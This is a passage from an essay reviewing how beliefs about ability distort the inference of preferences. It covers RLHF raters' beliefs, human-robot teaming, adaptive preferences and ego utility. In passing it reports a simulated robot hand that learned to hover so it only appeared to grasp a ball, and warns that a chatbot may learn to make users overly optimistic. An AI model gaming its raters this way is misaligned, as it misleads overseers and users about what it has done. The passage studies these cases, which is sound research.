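Before watching, people thought the humanoid was more likely than the wheeled robot to spill the coffee (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). GeReL recovered both differences from the ratings alone. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

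This is the most direct demonstration that ignoring raters' beliefs can reverse an inferred preference in real people. But the experiment had 24 participants and used two survey questions as the standard of truth. The robot's appearance also changed both what people believed and what they wanted, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if only one had changed.

Gong and Zhang avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming a particular way of reasoning, but they accept that several combinations of reward and belief may still fit the ratings. The result then depends partly on the method's starting assumptions. That may be adequate for a coffee robot, where designers can list the likely misunderstandings, but less so for an unfamiliar machine.

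### Robots and people learning about each other

A robot that works alongside someone doesn't have to infer her beliefs from a fixed set of ratings. It can show her what it can do. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot that tracks three things at once: what its partner wants, what she can do, and what she thinks the robot can do. They describe capability as the chance that an attempted action succeeds, and keep it separate from physics:

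P(next state | attempt) = Σ P(next state | outcome) × P(outcome | attempt)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, success and failure. The first probability is the same for everyone, and the second describes a particular person or robot. The robot estimates the second by counting successes and failures. If it starts with a count of one for each, it puts her chance of success at 50%, and after seeing her fail three times, it lowers this to 20%.

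In their task, a human and a robot shopped together from a list that only the human could see. She couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaning product, and the robot couldn't pick up small sweets. A robot that didn't know about her limitation might see that she never took the cleaning product and conclude that it wasn't on the list. The researchers therefore let both partners signal what they couldn't do. For example, the robot could hover over the sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up. When planning, the robot gave extra reward to actions that made her beliefs about it more accurate.

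The researchers excluded four of the 28 participants, who had failed a consistency check. Over the last three of five rounds, people working with this robot earned more than those whose robot inferred only the shopping list (p = 0.002). Their beliefs about the robot also became more accurate over time. They reported more trust in it (p = 0.037), but the other three survey questions showed no significant difference. The trust result also wouldn't meet the stricter threshold that Lee and colleagues applied to the individual rounds.

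The comparison robot had neither the estimates of capability nor the incentive to teach, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped. The model also assumes that people know their own abilities. This is reasonable when someone can't touch a bottle, but not when they have to guess how well they would do in an arithmetic tournament.

### Should raters imagine a perfect agent?

Researchers disagree about whether raters should judge an agent against perfect action or against what it can realistically do. The answer depends largely on how the program uses the ratings.

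Suppose the agent learns to do whatever raters prefer, and the raters don't mind heights. If they imagine a perfect driver, they will favour the cliff road. But if the car actually hits the barrier on 10% of trips, taking that road will lose 4 euros per trip on average compared with going inland. Dandekar's argument for realistic beliefs is strongest here, because the raters' assumption about the car's ability directly affects what it learns to do.

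However, realistic ratings can go out of date. If raters correctly assume a 10% chance, they favour the inland road. Further training may reduce the chance to 1%, but a car that follows the old ratings will keep going inland and give up 5 euros per trip. To avoid this, raters would have to predict how capable the agent will be after training, which even its developers may not know. Ratings that assume perfect action avoid this problem because that standard doesn't change as the agent improves.

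A program can avoid both losses by recovering the reward function and then planning with the car's true abilities. It matters less whether the raters' assumption is realistic than whether the program uses that same assumption to interpret their ratings. If Ruth's ratings reflect a 10% chance and the program uses that figure, it will correctly infer that she doesn't mind heights. If her belief is unknown, asking her to imagine a perfect driver could help, provided she can do it.

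*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the two. It compares the best achievable result with what the agent in the clip would go on to achieve, so it needs a record of which policy produced each clip. Without that record, it may wrongly attribute the results of poor driving to bad luck on the road. The method improved performance in simulated robot-control tasks. But it would still be wrong about Ruth, because a record of how the car drives doesn't show what she believes about it.

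Developers also have some influence over how people rate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make participants' comparisons fit a chosen model without changing what they valued. Showing people each clip's calculated regret or summed reward worked well, and so did training them to use one of these measures. Changing only the wording of the question had a less consistent effect. When trained participants applied their training to a new task, their comparisons no longer fit one of the two models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.

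A developer could therefore choose an assumption, teach it to raters and use the same assumption in the program. I expect this to work best in tasks where raters can tell what a perfect agent would do. Where they can't, asking them to imagine one may give them another wrong belief, so it would be safer to tell them what the real agent can do or show them how its actions turned out.

### What this means for language models

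No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether raters' beliefs about a language model's abilities change how they rate it. One reason may be that raters usually compare complete answers. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications of RLHF to language models treat each answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that this largely removes the differences between preference models, and that, to their knowledge, developers haven't yet widely trained models on comparisons of whole conversations.

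A complete answer may still have consequences that the rater hasn't seen. If someone asks a chatbot which product to buy and rates the conversation immediately, her rating depends on her prediction of how well the product will suit her. A chatbot trained on such ratings may learn to make her too optimistic. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of the advice before collecting the rating. Like showing Ruth the whole trip, this means the rater doesn't have to predict the outcome, but here the prediction is about the product rather than the chatbot's skill.

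Raters may also be wrong about what an agent has already done. Lang and Forré describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball because, from the camera's position, it looked to raters as though it was holding the ball. A program that took this belief into account could infer that the raters approved of grasping. Lang and Forré work out when knowing raters' beliefs is enough to recover what they want, and suggest using language models to represent those beliefs, but they haven't tested this on people. A full account of ratings would need to include raters' beliefs about both what the agent has done and what will happen next.

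Beliefs about capability should matter more when people judge unfinished work, such as the first steps of a proof. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue. Which line of reasoning a rater prefers may therefore depend on whether they expect a good or poor continuation. Their training method, RePO, uses regret that accounts for the policy that actually continues the reasoning, and it improved results on mathematical problems and human preference data. These results support the method but don't show that raters' beliefs about the model caused the ratings.

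The same dependence on skill can arise without human raters. To label a step in a mathematical solution, developers often let a model continue from that step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose a strong model reaches the answer 90% of the time after a clever substitution, but a weak model does so only 10% of the time. Both succeed half the time after a laborious calculation. The substitution would then score higher than the calculation if the strong model were used for labelling, but lower if the weak one were. A model trained on the weak model's labels could learn to avoid a method it could use well.

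## When a belief about ability changes the want

Every method of separating wants from ability beliefs assumes that the want stays fixed while the belief varies. If Ruth enters the tournament after an experimenter tells her that her chance of winning is 40%, the observer concludes that she wanted the prize all along, but the news might also have made her want it more. People sometimes lose interest in what they think they can't have, and some care about what a task will reveal about them as well as what it pays, so correcting such people's beliefs about their ability also changes what they want.

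### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this process *adaptive preference formation*. In *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983), he uses it to question utilitarianism, the view that we should judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox who thinks they are sour. Yet the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he won't get them.

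Elster defines adaptive preferences narrowly, as Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development*. The person must once have wanted the thing, and the want must change without their awareness or control. Wishful thinking is different because it changes how people see their situation instead of what they want. Elster also expects adaptive preferences to be reversible, whereas changes from learning tend to last.

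The economist Amartya Sen uses the idea more broadly, to include people who never wanted something because they grew up without it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes him as writing that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire". His best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, who tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. The survey asked about health rather than wants, so it supports Sen's point only indirectly. But if people can get used to being ill, they may also stop wanting what would make them well.

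Nussbaum objects that giving up an unreachable goal is often sensible. A short adult who stops dreaming of basketball stardom has adapted much as the fox did, and is probably better off. Nussbaum argues that we need an account of what people are entitled to, such as good health and freedom from violence, to say which adaptations are harmful.

### Has the want gone?

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most supposed cases of adaptive preference involve no change in preference. Vasanti, one of the women Nussbaum interviewed in India, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought leaving would make her homeless. When her family unexpectedly took her in, she left. On Baber's reading, Vasanti had always ranked a home without beatings first, and was wrong only about whether she could have it.

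Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose, given the relevant information, so a person can have one without feeling any longing. The fox would still jump if the grapes came within reach, so by this definition he prefers them even while he calls them sour. Elster would say that the fox's desire disappeared and then came back. Both accounts predict the same jump, so we can't tell from the fox's choice which is right. Baber's description is more useful to an observer who wants to know how someone ranks outcomes regardless of how likely those outcomes are.

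Baber contrasts these cases with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. Some of the hostages grew attached to their captors, rejected official help and, once freed, defended the robbers. They no longer wanted help that they would once have accepted, even though it was available.

This suggests testing whether the want survived by making the option available. If the person takes it, that is good evidence that the want survived, or at least that it could easily return. Refusal is weaker evidence that the want has gone because, as Baber notes, people who have long been disappointed may doubt that the offer is real.

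The answer can also depend on how broadly we describe the want. The economist Gary Becker observed that women and minorities often underinvest in their own education because they grew up believing they couldn't do certain things. Nussbaum points out that such a woman may want a flourishing life as much as anyone. Her general want is intact, but a false belief has led her to want little schooling. An observer who records only what she wants from schooling will treat the effect of the belief as a preference.

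### Do expecting and valuing move together?

*Expectancy-value* theory explains motivation by how likely people think success is and how much they value it. The two factors need not be independent. In the 1950s, John Atkinson proposed that success is worth more when it is harder to achieve, and set its value at 1 minus its probability. By his formula, if Ruth came to believe her chance of winning was 40% rather than 20%, she would value winning at 0.6 rather than 0.8. In later surveys by Jacquelynne Eccles, Allan Wigfield and others, schoolchildren instead tended to value the subjects they expected to do well in.

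Surveys alone can't show whether confidence causes interest or the reverse. A child who loves maths may practise more and become confident, or a confident child may come to love maths. Encouragement from parents could also produce both.

Experiments that assign feedback at random can test one of these directions. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants in total. In five, people did a practice trial of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback at random. In the other, the feedback was about their academic performance. Participants then predicted how they would feel about future success, and those given poor feedback dismissed the value of succeeding. The experiments took place in Norway and the United States, according to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*.

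Because people were randomly assigned to get poor feedback, the feedback must have caused the difference. The obvious explanation is that it lowered their expectations, but poor feedback can also hurt people's mood or pride. Also, predicting how success would feel isn't quite the same as wanting it. Someone who says that success wouldn't matter much may be protecting herself from disappointment, and might still eagerly pursue it if she had a real chance.

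People seem to adjust their wants to what they expect even when the outcome doesn't depend on their own ability. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, proposed that people begin to rationalise political outcomes before they happen. In two studies, participants adjusted how desirable they considered future events they weren't responsible for. So the effect of feedback on value may be part of a more general tendency to adjust wants to fit expectations.

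### When people value the belief itself

A belief about ability can also be something that people care about for its own sake. Köszegi (2006), in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*, models a person who gets *ego utility* from thinking that she is good enough for an ambitious task. Her total utility is

money earned + w × ego utility

where w is how much her self-image matters to her. The model has two periods, and both terms count in each.

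A simplified version with invented numbers shows how an observer can mistake this for dislike of the task. Clara can take 5 euros or sit a test that pays 20 euros if she passes. People with a talent for the test pass 70% of the time, and others pass 20% of the time. She neither likes nor dislikes the test itself, but believing she probably has the talent is worth 12 euros to her. She values each option at the expected money plus the expected value of her self-image afterwards.

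| Her belief that she has the talent | Believed chance of passing | Value of the test | Value of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 8 + 4.80 = 12.80 euros | 5 + 0 = 5 euros | takes the test |
| 60% | 50% | 10 + 6 = 16 euros | 5 + 12 = 17 euros | declines |
| 90% | 65% | 13 + 12 = 25 euros | 5 + 12 = 17 euros | takes the test |

When her belief in her talent is at 60%, failing the test would reduce it to 36%, and she has a 50% chance of failing. She therefore expects to lose 6 euros' worth of self-image by taking the test. An observer who knows that she puts her chance of passing at 50% will still infer that she dislikes the test by more than 5 euros. Measuring her belief more accurately wouldn't help, because the observer has left out a second way that the belief affects her choice.

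Her apparent taste also changes with her confidence. At 90% confidence, even a failure would leave her fairly sure of her talent, so the apparent dislike disappears. At 40%, she has no good self-image to lose and a pass would give her one, so she seems to have a liking for the test worth 4.80 euros. An observer who measured her taste at one level of confidence and assumed it was fixed would misjudge it at other levels.

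Köszegi's model has the same pattern. People who think they are good enough, but aren't sure, may avoid the ambitious task to protect their self-image. People disappointed by a first attempt may try again at an expected loss, hoping to restore their self-image. In the model, people can also gather free information about themselves before they choose, and they tend to stop when they like what they have learned, so too many end up believing that they are suited to the ambitious task. As w grows, this overconfidence increases, but the probability that they attempt the task falls towards zero. An analyst who relied on a survey would see confident people avoiding profitable work and conclude that they strongly disliked it.

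One remedy is to make both options equally informative about Clara's ability. Suppose she has already done the test, will learn the result whatever she decides, and is choosing only how to be paid. Both options now put her self-image at the same risk, so she chooses the one with more money. Köszegi shows that this holds in his model too. But if Clara had also disliked sitting the test, this design would have removed the effect of that dislike on her choice. To separate the dislike from her concern for her self-image, the observer could have her sit the test either way and vary only whether she learns the result.

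### Confidence as a source of effort

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole add a more practical reason to value confidence: it helps people keep going. In their model, people give extra weight to the present, so they give up on projects they had hoped to finish.

Suppose a project takes effort worth 3 euros and pays 10 euros later if it succeeds. When planning ahead, Clara thinks it worthwhile if her chance of success is above 30%. When the day comes, she gives future rewards only half their weight, so she works only if she thinks her chance is above 60%. She now thinks her true chance is equally likely to be 50% or 80%. The average is 65%, so she will work if she learns nothing further, and the project is worth 6.50 − 3 = 3.50 euros to her as she plans ahead. If she learns her true chance, she will work only if it is 80%. The project is then worth 5 euros half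 the time and nothing otherwise, or 2.50 euros on average.

She would therefore give up as much as 1 euro to stay ignorant. This could explain why people turn down accurate feedback, or even sabotage themselves. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people with fragile confidence chose to take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test. In the model, they do this to make the result uninformative, so that they stay motivated. To an observer, though, they would seem not to care about doing well.

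If someone's confidence is already too low for her to start work, information can only help, so the model predicts that she will seek it. Confidence can also reduce effort, for example when a student who is sure of passing an exam decides to study less.

In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy or hard general knowledge quizzes to raise or lower participants' confidence, then had them work in teams on a task where effort achieved more for abler people. Overconfident participants worked harder and earned more for their teams. They need not have valued success more, because people who think they are able expect their effort to achieve more in such a task. Their extra effort also made success more likely, so a belief about ability can partly bring about the result it predicts.

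### Why choices cannot show which options help

Even someone who knows her own ability and chooses perfectly may not reveal what makes her better off. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, write h(x | X) for how happy a person is with option x when she chooses it from the set X. Her choice shows that x makes her happier than anything else in X would, but not whether she would be happier choosing from a different set. Adding the same number to the happiness of every option in X doesn't change her choice from X, however large the number. Any pattern of behaviour is therefore consistent with any set being the one that makes her happiest.

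Kőszegi and Rabin's extreme example is someone who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were unavoidable. We can rule this out by common sense, but not from her choices. A more plausible case is a person who always shares. She may enjoy being able to share, or she may share only from guilt and wish that nobody had given her the option.

The tournament could work in the same way. Suppose Peter's happiness is 5 if he is offered only the piece rate, 3 if he refuses a tournament and feels like a coward, and 2 if he enters. He refuses, but he would have been happier if nobody had offered him the tournament. Asking whether he wants it removed doesn't reveal this if removing it feels as cowardly as refusing it, because his happiness is then 3 either way.

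Beliefs about oneself raise a similar problem. Let h(q) be Clara's happiness when she believes she has the talent with probability q. Her choices about what to find out can show whether she prefers certainty to doubt, but not whether she would be happier thinking herself more able. The good and bad news she might receive must average out to what she already believes, so adding any multiple of q to h(q) changes the expected happiness from every option by the same amount and leaves her choices unchanged.

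Kőszegi and Rabin think it is often reasonable, when assessing welfare, to assume that happiness doesn't depend on the set of options. Where that assumption is doubtful, they recommend measuring happiness directly.

### Which wants should a system learn?

If beliefs about ability can change wants, a system that learns what people want also needs a rule for which wants count. Suppose Clara has failed at maths for years and now says she doesn't care about it. The system could act on what she wants now, on what she would want if she judged her ability accurately, or on what she would want after some success.

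The advantage of going by Clara's present wants is that nobody else decides what is good for her. Nussbaum, who rejects this approach as a basis for political principles, agrees that it is motivated by respect for people. But if Clara lost interest in maths because she thought it was beyond her, a helper that stops offering it will keep her from finding out if she was wrong. Becker's example is circular in the same way, since people who invest less in their education because others expect little of them do become less productive.

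The economist John Harsanyi proposed instead to satisfy a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a suitable state of mind. For a belief about ability, this means correcting Clara's estimate of her chances and seeing what she then wants. The main attraction of this approach is that it changes only a factual belief, and Clara can check the evidence herself.

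Accurate beliefs about present chances may not be enough, though. Nussbaum also interviewed Jayamma, who hauled bricks for less pay than men. Baber thinks she rightly believed that no better job was available. If so, she has no false belief to correct, and the helper would have to ask how she ranks jobs she can't currently get. A person may also still feel inferior after learning the facts. Nussbaum doubts that anyone can define a "suitable state of mind" without deciding that people ought to be free of fear and to respect themselves, which are judgments about value. And someone like Clara, who cares about her self-image or relies on confidence to keep working, may not want accurate information that would damage either.

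What people want after succeeding is informed by experience. John Stuart Mill supported liberty partly because he thought that people who had lived both with and without it preferred it. Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh who had not complained about dirty water until a government programme taught them about health. She reports that they were glad of the change and wouldn't choose to go back.

But an experience that seems to reveal a want may have created it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. If Clara enjoys maths after a month of coaching, she may have discovered an old interest or acquired a new one. Her approval can't by itself justify the coaching, because people can come to approve of those who harm them, as the Stockholm hostages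 did of their captors. The choice of experience also matters, because a month of music might have made her a keen musician instead.

Both alternatives to present wants can be criticised as paternalistic. The philosopher Jessica Begon describes the worry that discounting people's strongly held preferences treats them as irrational and further excludes groups who already have little say. Serene Khader, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, wants to treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among poor options. Kőszegi and Rabin, however, argue that refusing to study mistakes for fear of the interventions that might follow is itself heavily paternalistic.

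Kanwal and Tran argue that there is no fixed want to find, because people form preferences through experience, the tools they use, and even the questions researchers ask them. An AI system that talks to Clara every day will influence what she wants whichever target its designers choose. They therefore propose that designers govern that influence so that her wants develop without manipulation, rest on sound information, and change in ways she endorses on reflection. This leaves designers with a difficult judgment, because Clara might endorse becoming a mathematician if the system encouraged her and endorse giving up maths if it didn't.

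For beliefs about ability, the accurate-belief target is the easiest to defend, provided that Clara can decline the information and the helper also asks what she would want if help made more things possible. The helper can then offer Clara experience, such as a short course that she is free to leave. Nussbaum has a similar goal in politics, where she wants people to be able to do certain things, whether or not they choose to. Even making an offer relies on the assumption that Clara is no worse off for having had to turn it down, which is one of the assumptions that Kőszegi and Rabin say no choice can test.
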